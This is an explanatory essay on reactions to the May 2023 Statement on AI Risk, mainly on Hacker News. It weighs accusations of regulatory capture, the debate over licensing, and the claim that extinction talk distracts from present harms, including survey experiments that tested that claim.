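# How Hacker News reacted to the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk

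## The Statement and the Hacker News threads about it

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It calls for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable AI systems. The statement soon reached the front page of Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site for programmers and startup founders. The most common objection there was that the companies wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules it must follow for its own benefit, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Another objection at the time was that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes.

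### Text and signatories

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Above this sentence on the web page is a preamble more than three times as long, which gives the Statement two purposes. The first is to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, which they find hard to do. The second is to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts share this concern, so that each of them knows the others do too. The preamble gives no argument that extinction is possible or likely, so the Statement's persuasive force depends on who signed it.

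More than 350 people had signed the statement at its release, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the New York Times story that broke the news to many readers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that the center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. The release listed the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. It then listed the lab heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

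Most of the signatories were academics, but a visitor to the CAIS page could easily have missed that. Of the first 50 signatories listed there in January 2026, 22 had posts only at universities or research institutes, 20 worked at companies that develop AI, counting one Google DeepMind researcher who was also a professor, and eight were in neither group. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were third, fourth and fifth. The order may have been different in 2023, but press coverage also emphasized industry, and the Times headline used the phrase "industry leaders".

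Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, was conspicuously absent from the signatories. So were Meta's leaders, as CAIS pointed out in its own release. Elon Musk was also absent, although he had signed an earlier open letter on AI that asked for much more.

### Why one sentence

Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told Roose that the organisation kept the statement to 22 words to unite people who worry about powerful AI but disagree about which risks are serious and what to do about them. CAIS did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, because such a list would dilute the message. The organisation first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then circulated in the labs, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out"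 for industry figures who had previously expressed such fears only in private.

The method helped build a coalition, but it had drawbacks. The German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that the sentence left out what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought they were, how to reduce them and who should do so. Signatories also interpreted it differently. Two days after the release, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who had signed, explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction, though he did worry about catastrophes from AI and robots that act on the physical world. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

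A sceptical reader could assume the statement supported a policy it didn't mention, just as easily as a signatory could sign it without believing in the risk, and in late May 2023 one policy was an obvious candidate.

### The pause letter and the licensing proposal

Two events that spring shaped how people read the Statement. The first was the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, published in March. As Goudarzi (2023) recalled in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day the Statement came out, the letter asked AI labs for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, citing an "out-of-control race", but few of them worked at the leading labs, whose work the pause would have delayed by half a year. The chief executives of those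 labs did sign the Statement, which committed them to nothing in particular.

The second event was Altman's appearance before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the Statement. He told the senators that the country needed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted by Wheeler (2023), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. The agency could also take licences away and would ensure that developers met safety standards. Altman's written testimony was a little looser. According to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. In the week before the Statement, Altman and two other OpenAI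 executives also proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The day after the hearing, BigDATAwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported that the licensing proposal had drawn disdain from some and applause from other AI experts. Commenters on Slashdot, an older news and discussion site with a similar technical readership, criticised it. Under Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO In 'Historic' Move Calls For Regulation Before Congress*, one predicted that Altman would invoke the danger of AI in public hands to protect his revenue and build a "competitive moat", a lasting advantage over competitors. Another thought licences would ensure that only the major players could build the technology, and concluded that the proposal was "not a safety net. It's a wall." Other users had rated that comment "Insightful".

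The suspicion began before the Statement, as a response to a specific proposal for licences. It carried over to the Statement, which Altman signed.

### How Hacker News works

The Statement got a respectful hearing outside the technical forums, but programmers were less receptive. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed coverage by the New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the Statement and added that his government was "looking very carefully at this". CAIS is not a neutral judge of its own campaign, but Sunak's public reply is easy to check.

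Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, created Hacker News, which Y Combinator runs. HackerNews Digest Daily's newsletter *Hacker News Top Stories with Summaries (May 27, 2023)* (2023) describes how the site works. Users submit links, other users vote on them, and the stories with the most votes appear on the front page. Each story has a page of comments, which are also ordered partly by votes, so popular comments rise to where more people will read and vote on them.

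Many of the users are software engineers, or people who have started companies or would like to. A rule that newcomers cannot afford to follow but established firms can would directly hurt some of them, which gives them a reason to be alert to such rules and also a personal stake in the argument. Loyalty to Altman evidently did not stop users from making that argument, even though he had once led Y Combinator and many of them would have known him from that role before OpenAI.

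### The threads

The evidence about the main Hacker News thread is brief and secondhand. It comes from a comment on a forum of the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic and intellectual community in which concern about extinction from AI is common. While the thread was still active, a forum member reported that the Statement had reached the Hacker News front page. According to this member, the most common objection was that the AI labs were attempting regulatory capture, and the thread's top two comments at the time both made this objection. The member also saw a good deal of disagreement and found some of the discussion surprisingly good.

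That description is probably right about the main point. Most people on the forum welcomed the Statement, some with delight, and they had no motive to exaggerate how badly it was received elsewhere. The praise for the quality of the discussion is a matter of taste. The comment gives no count of how many people alleged capture, defended the signatories, or thought the technology too weak to threaten anyone. "Most common" could mean a large majority of the critics or only the largest of several groups.

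The position of the first two comments is weaker evidence of what readers as a whole believed than it looks, because the order also reflects timing and familiarity. The ranking changes by the minute, and a comment posted in the first few minutes can collect votes before it has much competition. The suspicion of regulatory capture was quick to write because people had been voicing it since the Senate hearing. A careful reply takes longer to write and appears lower on the page.

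Discussion of the Statement also took place on other pages. Users appear to have submitted press reports about it at least five times on 30 May, under headlines such as "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". On Slashdot, the Times story alone, titled *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, drew 199 comments.

Hacker News users voiced the same suspicion in another thread, *Why is OpenAI pushing for regulation so much?*, which concerned OpenAI's campaign for regulation rather than the Statement. The user foadm called the dangers of AI "ridiculously overstated" and asked how exactly AI could lead to something horrible and what OpenAI really wanted. The surviving copy is undated, but its links suggest that it is from the spring of 2023. All five replies in that copy gave some version of regulatory capture as at least one of OpenAI's motives, ranging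 from a two-word mention to an accusation that OpenAI was spreading "doomsday tales" to get governments to wipe out open-source models.

Users suggested various other motives. In the reply that foadm accepted as the answer, the user argued that frightening talk helps the business by creating excitement, and that it steers regulation towards fictional dangers and away from practical ones. Of the five replies, only this one included an outright claim that language models pose no existential threat. Another user suggested that OpenAI expected regulation anyway and wanted the goodwill that comes from asking for it first. A third thought Altman's side was promoting Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by scanning their eyes. Nobody defended the warnings or answered the first question by describing how a disaster might happen.

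The agreement among all five is not decisive, because foadm had nearly supplied the answer by asking for "alternative motives" and suggesting that large corporations make deals with governments so that competitors are unlikely to emerge. People who thought OpenAI sincere had little reason to reply. One of the five quoted Adam Smith on how meetings between people of the same trade end in conspiracies against the public, then called the view cynical and admitted to being unable to prove it.

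### Comment sections and polls

In the same effective altruism discussion, another member said the charge of regulatory capture was common in the comments under a Financial Times article too, and took this as a hint of how less technical people might see the matter. That is a reasonable guess, but Financial Times commenters are also self-selected, and many of them presumably follow business closely enough to think of barriers to entry unprompted.

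Polls avoid some of this because the pollster picks whom to ask. In July 2023, YouGov put the Statement's exact sentence to 1,001 US voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for regulating AI, and 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites this figure and two others that show how much the result depends on who answers. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same sentence. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put it to people attending a talk at Harvard by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after the event, 93% agreed before the talk.

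Some of that gap may come from age or from two years of progress in AI, but a good part must come from who chooses to attend a talk with that title. Kestin and Soares make the same point about their sample. Self-selection also affects Hacker News threads, but in the opposite direction, since people who are annoyed by a story have more reason to comment than people who agree with it.

The 70% result doesn't conflict with the thread, because YouGov asked voters whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, while the commenters were mostly disputing why the heads of AI companies had signed a sentence saying so. A voter could agree with every word of the Statement and still think that Altman wanted licences to keep competitors out.

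## The suspicion that AI companies wanted rules to keep out rivals

Commenters who accused the AI companies of seeking regulatory capture rarely spelled out the whole argument. It has five steps:

1. The leading companies fear competitors who can offer similar models cheaply, above all open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
2. The companies warn the public and politicians that AI could cause a catastrophe.
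3. Governments respond by requiring licences or expensive safety tests.
4. Complying costs a small developer roughly as much as a large one, so small developers give up or never start.
5. The leading companies keep their customers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the fourth step works. Suppose a licence costs any developer $5 million a year in tests, audits and legal work. A company with an annual budget of $2 billion would spend 0.25% of it on the licence. A startup with a budget of $10 million would spend 50%, and would probably close. The large company would also pay $5 million, but it would still gain by asking for the rule if the startup would otherwise have taken more than that from its profits.

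Five days after the Statement, an article in the Telegraph made the same point, arguing that large companies can manage excessive regulation but "for new entrants it can be a killer". Developers of open-weight models would have a further problem, which money might not solve. Once they have published a model's parameters, they can't watch for misuse or switch the model off if a regulator withdraws the licence, as a company that runs a model on its own servers can.

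### The "no moat" memo

Hacker News users had a document to support the first step. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published on 4 May 2023, reproduced a leaked memo by a Google researcher. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023), citing Bloomberg, named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had posted the memo on Google's internal servers in early April.

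Sernau argued that while Google and OpenAI were watching each other, open-source developers were overtaking both. In March, someone leaked the parameters of Meta's language model LLaMA, and outsiders began adapting it with low-rank adaptation, which stores the changes to a model in matrices up to several thousand times smaller than a full update. This let them customise a model in hours on consumer hardware. According to Sernau, these developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

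Some of his evidence was weaker than it sounds. He reported that when users compared ChatGPT with Koala, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers had trained for $100, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. That figure counts ties in Koala's favour, and even according to the memo, ChatGPT was still slightly ahead. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they asked.

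The memo was still widely read. Zemlin (2025) recalled in *We Have No Moat* that it drew thousands of comments on Hacker News. In the thread that foadm started about OpenAI's campaign for regulation, the user rvz linked to the memo as evidence that open-source research threatened OpenAI's business. The thread must therefore be later than 4 May, and it is probably earlier than the Statement, since nobody in the thread mentions it.

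The memo is decent evidence that at least one senior engineer at a leading lab saw cheap open models as a commercial threat, but it is no evidence of a plan to stop them through regulation. Sernau didn't suggest asking governments for anything. He wanted Google to cooperate with open-source developers and publish the parameters of some small models, because he thought tight control only made the alternatives more attractive. He was also writing about Google's strategy, and knew OpenAI's strategy only from the outside.

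Others raised this suspicion after Altman's Senate hearing. That week Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called licensing "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" and warned of compliance costs that would hinder competition. In a Hacker News thread about regulating AI, one user wrote that licensing would build power and a moat without leading to better software. Rickard (2023), in *On Regulating AI*, was more careful. He listed genuine concern about an existential threat and regulatory capture as separate hypotheses, though a company could easily have both motives. He also noted that almost every large technology company had tried capture at some point.

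### Whether the signatories meant it

Critics tended to combine three accusations: that the signatories did not believe their own warning, that the warning was advertising, and that it would lead to rules protecting large companies, whatever anyone intended. Peritract's reply, which foadm accepted as the answer, contains all three. Besides making the point about excitement, Peritract called the talk of a "robot god" a "honey trap for the credulous, laid by profiteers", and expected regulation to make it harder for competitors to succeed. These accusations need separate answers, because a scientist's sincerity, for example, doesn't affect what a licence would cost a startup.

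People most often answered the charge of insincerity by pointing to who had signed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, collected reactions to it in *AI #14*. One came from Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, who counted more than 250 university professors among the signatories. He argued that they had no incentive to hype companies' products or distract from their business models. Supporters of the Statement shared his chart of the breakdown.

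That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the whole Statement was an industry ploy, but it does little to answer suspicion of the executives, whom most commenters had in mind. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* accepted the academics' sincerity but not that of executives who called AI a threat to civilisation while "rapidly deploying" it. One member of the effective altruism forum relayed a possible motive for professors too. If they can do little about a danger except sign statements, it might excuse them from changing their own work. Perhaps it does for some, but that is a much vaguer incentive than a share of the AI market.

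Ben Thompson counted the statement's signatories by employer in *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, which he wrote for his business newsletter, Stratechery, in the autumn of 2023. He found 81 from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and seven from Microsoft. Apple and Amazon had none, and Meta, which was releasing its models openly, had two junior employees. Thompson argued that the companies benefiting most from AI seemed the most invested in alarming Washington, which would make sense if regulation locks in the current leaders. He called this reading "ultra-cynical".

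The signature counts fit Thompson's theory, but they would fit others about as well. Google had the most signatories, though Thompson thought it had been slow to release products. He explained this by saying that caution suits a slow company. If being ahead and being slow both count as motives for signing, almost any distribution of signatures would confirm his theory. Sincere belief would produce a similar pattern. People who expect AI to become powerful enough to be dangerous are more likely to work at OpenAI or Anthropic, which were founded to build such systems, than at Apple.

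Some direct evidence suggests that Altman's fear of AI was sincere. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* recalls that he had said in an interview earlier in 2023 that "the worst case is lights-out for all of us". He told the senators that fear of causing significant harm was why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI. But the interview came only months before the licensing proposal, when he already had a company to protect. Sincerity is easier to argue for people who weren't running AI companies. On the day of the Statement, Cate Hall, another of the people Mowshowitz quoted, thanked friends who had worked on the problem for a decade "in the face of mockery or indifference". People who put up with that for so long were probably not doing it to win a licensing rule.

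The capture theory doesn't explain why Schneier signed, since he had no AI model to sell. He didn't believe in the risk of extinction either. He said he had read the statement as a comparison that placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk to take seriously but not panic about. He considered spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He realised only when he saw the headlines that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

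Few other signatories can have made the same mistake, since "extinction" is the fifth word of the sentence. The professors' signatures that Belfield counted are good evidence that most of the support did not come from people with products to sell. But as Schneier's account shows, they are weaker evidence of how likely each professor thought extinction was. Someone could honestly sign whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

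### Fear as advertising

The second accusation was that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom *AI #14* quotes, thought the signatories wanted to convince everyone that AI was "very, very powerful", when in fact it used human data to guess words or pixels. He accepted that many of them were sincere. Mowshowitz found that combination amusing, but the two views are compatible, since a company can hire people who believe in a danger and publicise their belief to attract attention.

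The statistician Nate Silver mocked the theory, writing sarcastically that suggesting your product could destroy civilisation "is actually just a clever marketing strategy". Such a warning would indeed be an odd way to sell most products to customers. The best response to Silver came from David Marcus, who asked whether a technology that powerful doesn't require enormous investment to "win the race". On this version, the warning is meant for investors, who might be attracted to a product that frightens other people.

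Talk of extinction could plausibly persuade investors that AI is immensely valuable, but this theory is hard to test. It also fits poorly with the capture theory, because some of the investors' money would go to new competitors, and the companies supposedly wanted fewer of those. The talk would also raise interest in Meta's models and in the open-source projects built on them. Someone who holds both theories has to assume that licensing would arrive soon enough to shut out the rivals the publicity had attracted.

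The advertising theory has lasted on Hacker News. A copy of the site's front page from late April 2026 shows a BBC article titled "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them" with 113 comments an hour after submission.

### Why they did not stop building

Many people who doubted the executives asked why they were still building the technology if they believed the warning. Denver Riggleman, a former US congressman, asked whether the chief executives would stop development or wait for legislation, and answered, "I think not." Thompson observed that their concern was apparently not strong enough to make them stop work.

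OpenAI had answered this eight days before the Statement, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman and two colleagues wrote there that stopping the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the potential benefits were huge, the cost of building it fell each year, and the number of groups trying was growing quickly. Stopping all of them would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. If this is right, one company that stops gives up its influence over the technology without preventing others from building it. The benefits the executives expected also gave them a positive reason to continue.

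Katja Grace, an AI researcher, described the trap in an article for Time that Mowshowitz quoted. A crowd is standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, so it would be safer to sprint first, more carefully than Bob would. Grace told the story to argue against racing. David Krueger, another AI researcher, made a similar criticism before a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. He said that people at the companies generally don't believe stopping everyone is possible, and that they are mistaken because governments could cut off the chips and energy that large data centres need. He thought the fear of someone else building it first was a real motive, and so was the desire to make "tons of money".

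Continuing to build AI is therefore fairly weak evidence that the executives were lying, though their answer is convenient, since it supports what a company would do for profit anyway. Their motives can't be inferred from the call for licences, because a company that sincerely believes it cannot stop alone should ask for rules that bind every developer at once, and a company that wants to burden its rivals should ask for much the same thing. The details of the proposed rules are more informative.

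### What the rules would do to small developers

The third accusation is about effects and doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so Belfield's count and Altman's earlier remarks are irrelevant to it. In the invented example, the startup pays half its budget for a licence whether the people who campaigned for the rule wanted profit or were professors who feared AI.

One reply to this suspicion is that the Statement doesn't propose any rules. Mowshowitz joked that the signatories were so crafty that "they didn't even mention regulations at all". Nobody can therefore work out the cost of compliance from the Statement alone. But an influential warning can help a licensing proposal like Altman's without mentioning it. Gregory Allen, whom Thompson had interviewed about US policy on AI chips, said that it was "really difficult to overstate" the Statement's impact in Washington.

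OpenAI's proposal is a more direct answer to the accusation. In the same post of 22 May, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which it called burdensome. It considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. The threshold in Altman's Senate proposal had the same purpose. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #12*, Altman did not want to shut out new entrants or open-source models. Under such a rule, the startup in the example would pay nothing for licences or audits. rvz accused OpenAI of wanting governments to "wipe out" open-source models, but OpenAI had publicly said it did not want this, at least for the models that existed in 2023.

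The exemption would probably have protected hobbyists and small startups well, but it would have done less for a company that was catching up with the leaders. A startup that grew until it spent $50 million a year and trained a model above the threshold would spend 10% of its budget on the same $5 million licence, still 40 times the share that the large company pays. If costs fall every year, as OpenAI itself claimed, more and more small developers would reach any fixed threshold. A regulator could keep raising it, but if models above the original level really are dangerous, they would still be dangerous when they cost less to train.

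OpenAI's post also raised the idea that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows at the frontier each year, which fits the capture theory less well. Such a limit would restrict OpenAI before almost anyone else, though it would also make a leading company harder to overtake. Altman's reaction to European regulation is similarly ambiguous. DW reported that he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI rules, then partly took the threat back. This could mean that he only liked regulation he had helped to write, but it also suggests that OpenAI did not think every expensive rule would benefit it.

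People outside the companies also proposed licensing. According to Understanding AI, Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review before anyone widely deployed a system like ChatGPT, similar to the one US regulators require for new drugs. His proposal would have covered products OpenAI wanted to exempt. It might also have been harder on startups, even though he did not run one of the leading labs.

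Whether shutting out some developers would be bad depends on how dangerous AI is. When someone asked Hinton about open-source AI at a talk that spring, he replied, "How do you feel about open source development of nuclear weapons?" People who agree with him will want licensing to stop some people from releasing powerful models, and will accept that this helps the remaining companies. For commenters like Peritract, who saw no such danger, licensing would only protect incumbents.

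## The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

People who called extinction talk a distraction were making up to three claims. The broadest is that the public has limited attention, which a speculative danger draws away from real ones. A narrower claim is that lawmakers will write rules for future systems but not for present ones. The third is that companies and researchers escape responsibility for harms they could fix now while everyone discusses what AI might do one day. A critic could be right about lawmakers and wrong about the public, so each claim needs its own evidence.

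Hacker News users discussed little of this in detail. Peritract mentioned the claim about lawmakers in foadm's thread, but only in passing. The fuller versions come from articles that academics, campaigners and journalists published in the two weeks after the Statement. Also outside Hacker News, Clive Robinson replied to a post on Schneier's blog, which has similarly technical readers. He brought up Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated debt claims against welfare recipients, and said innocent people had lost their homes because of such systems.

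### The fast.ai essay

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), an essay dated 30 May, gave the fullest version of this objection that week. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Arvind Narayanan studies AI's effects on society, and Jeremy Howard works at fast.ai, which published the essay. They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a future system going rogue and wiping out humanity. But they thought a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other AI risks were just as important and much more urgent.

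Lazar and colleagues argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. Researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination. But Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. In that case, they argued, society should first address harms that it can reduce now, including inequality and the loss of freedom to "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations". They also asked why anyone should expect society to cope with future risks if it won't do the hard work on present ones.

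Lazar and colleagues' other main argument was about power. They expected that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They thought the greatest risks of technology had historically come from people who used it to gather wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to do that. They argued that the rules those leaders proposed for future rogue systems would strengthen that position. They wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and can adapt to new ones, and more influence for groups that had warned about AI for years with less attention. They also wanted someone to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building "god-like AI" at all.

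Many signatories probably thought that dangerous systems might be years away and that preparing for them would also take years. The choice the commenters offered leaves out this position. A town that expects a flood in ten years and needs nine to build a barrier should start soon, even if it has more immediate problems. The argument about rogue humans is stronger, but it only partly supports putting present harms first, because catastrophic misuse of a future model is also a future risk, and some of the same precautions would apply.

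Schneier quoted the essay two days later and agreed that more urgent risks deserved more weight. Signing the statement didn't commit him to the opposite view, but it helped produce headlines about extinction.

### Lawmakers and blame

In the Atlantic article *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, Wong (2023) concentrated on regulation. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told him that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said a new agency of the kind Altman wanted could take decades to achieve anything. Wong wrote that governments could act sooner by making companies document their training data, holding them accountable for libel or false medical advice, or simply enforcing existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. Albert Fox Cahn, who campaigns against mass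 surveillance, said that a store that systematically targets Black customers violates civil rights law whether a person or an algorithm makes the decisions.

A government can license future models and still enforce those laws. It is reasonable to worry about time, though, since a legislature can hold only so many hearings. Many of the experts Wong interviewed also doubted that AI would progress much beyond its abilities in 2023. Later progress has proved them wrong, but their case for acting on present harms didn't depend on that doubt, because, as they told Wong, AI could hurt people without advancing at all.

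The accusation about blame was sharpest at RightsCon, a digital rights conference held in Costa Rica in June. Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, a newsletter for MIT Technology Review, reported that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of existential risk a "diversion tactic". Gebru argued that it ascribes agency to a tool, and said it came from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, made a similar complaint in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker listed concrete harms, including exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes, all of which a company could address without waiting for any discovery.

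Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked, "Whose extinction?" She found the concern for humanity's future "a bit cynical" when AI was already harming marginalised people. Raji suggested to Wong that the warning got a hearing anyway because present harms fall mainly on people who are easy to ignore, while the collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too.

It is hard to tell whether extinction talk lets companies escape blame. An executive who says the technology might kill everyone invites questions about its other effects, and reporters did ask such questions. OpenAI told Wong that its mission required work on "both current and longer-term risks". That was easy to say, and it didn't specify how the company would divide its effort.

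### The missing mention of climate change

Lazar and colleagues noticed that the Statement named pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change. Stephen Downes, a Canadian who writes about learning and technology, noticed this too, and remarked that even an extinction-level event apparently won't capture the public imagination "without the right publicity". To anyone who already suspected that talk of extinction was a distraction, the omission looked like an example of it.

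Supporters on the effective altruism forum gave several reasons for leaving climate change out of the statement. One thought pandemics and nuclear weapons were closer parallels because they involve fewer actors and could cause sudden disaster, while climate change is gradual and tied to daily life. Another expected the comparison to draw attacks from both sides of US politics, because the left would see too little concern for the climate and the right would conclude that AI risk was as fake as climate change. A third said that many people would refuse to treat AI as being as serious as climate change, and that the statement was meant to win wide support.

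These were supporters' guesses, not an explanation from CAIS. They are believable, but the tactical ones partly support the critics, because they imply that CAIS chose its examples partly for their appeal. However, the words "such as" show that the two risks are examples, not a complete list, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the statement as written.

### "Yes/and"

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had anticipated the general objection. Its preamble to the statement begins by acknowledging many other "important and urgent risks from AI". CAIS's LinkedIn announcement, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30* reproduced, listed eight of them, including misinformation, bias, job displacement and lethal autonomous weapons. According to the announcement, societies can manage several risks at once, so the right approach is "yes/and", not "either/or". Hendrycks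 said the same, and Popular Science quoted him as calling it reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks CAIS wanted people to forget about bias. It is a weaker answer to the claim that extinction talk draws readers' attention away from present harms, because that could happen whatever the organisers intended. The sentence that newspapers printed mentions no AI risk except extinction.

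Belfield's count of professors does little to answer this objection, because a sincere professor can distract people as effectively as an insincere executive. Professors may also prefer a distant problem because it is more interesting or because, as the forum member quoted earlier suggested, they don't have to do anything about it today. Some of the complaint is aimed specifically at academics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers on present harms accuse those worried about extinction of drawing away funding, recruiting students more effectively and placing sympathisers in influential posts. Those worried about extinction dispute that any such imbalance exists.

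Bristow and colleagues seem right to trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard any time spent on it as wasted, even if it takes nothing from work on bias, while someone who puts it at 10% may accept some loss of attention to other problems. Whether extinction talk causes such a loss is a separate question that researchers can test.

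### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested the claim about public attention. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, or 10,800 people in total. Nobody took part twice.

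In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated statements about all three topics. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

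The existential headlines did raise concern about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of immediate risks should fall at the same time. These are the changes in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
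|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for several to pass that test by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

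Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a 0.42-point drop in perceived impact in the second study, is the largest change in the table and narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. On its own, that drop would give critics some support, but the larger third study found a small rise. The 95% confidence interval for that rise, estimated from the unadjusted p-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight distraction effect but not with one as large as the earlier drop.

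Participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, regardless of which headlines they had read. This is evidence against the idea that a few alarming stories can make people forget about bias or lost jobs.

The experiments are limited even as a test of public opinion. They measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to months of coverage. By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so any lasting effect of that news would be present in every group. A person can also rate two dangers as serious without having time to act on both. Hoes's summary in a University of Zurich press release was more modest than the paper's title, saying only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

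### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

The experiments don't show how talk of extinction affects the people many critics had in mind, those who decide which bills to draft, which groups to fund or which stories to run. Extinction did reach political agendas. A week after the Statement, the Center for AI Safety reported that a new White House research plan called for work on existential risk from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, notes that the subject had also reached Downing Street and the European Parliament.

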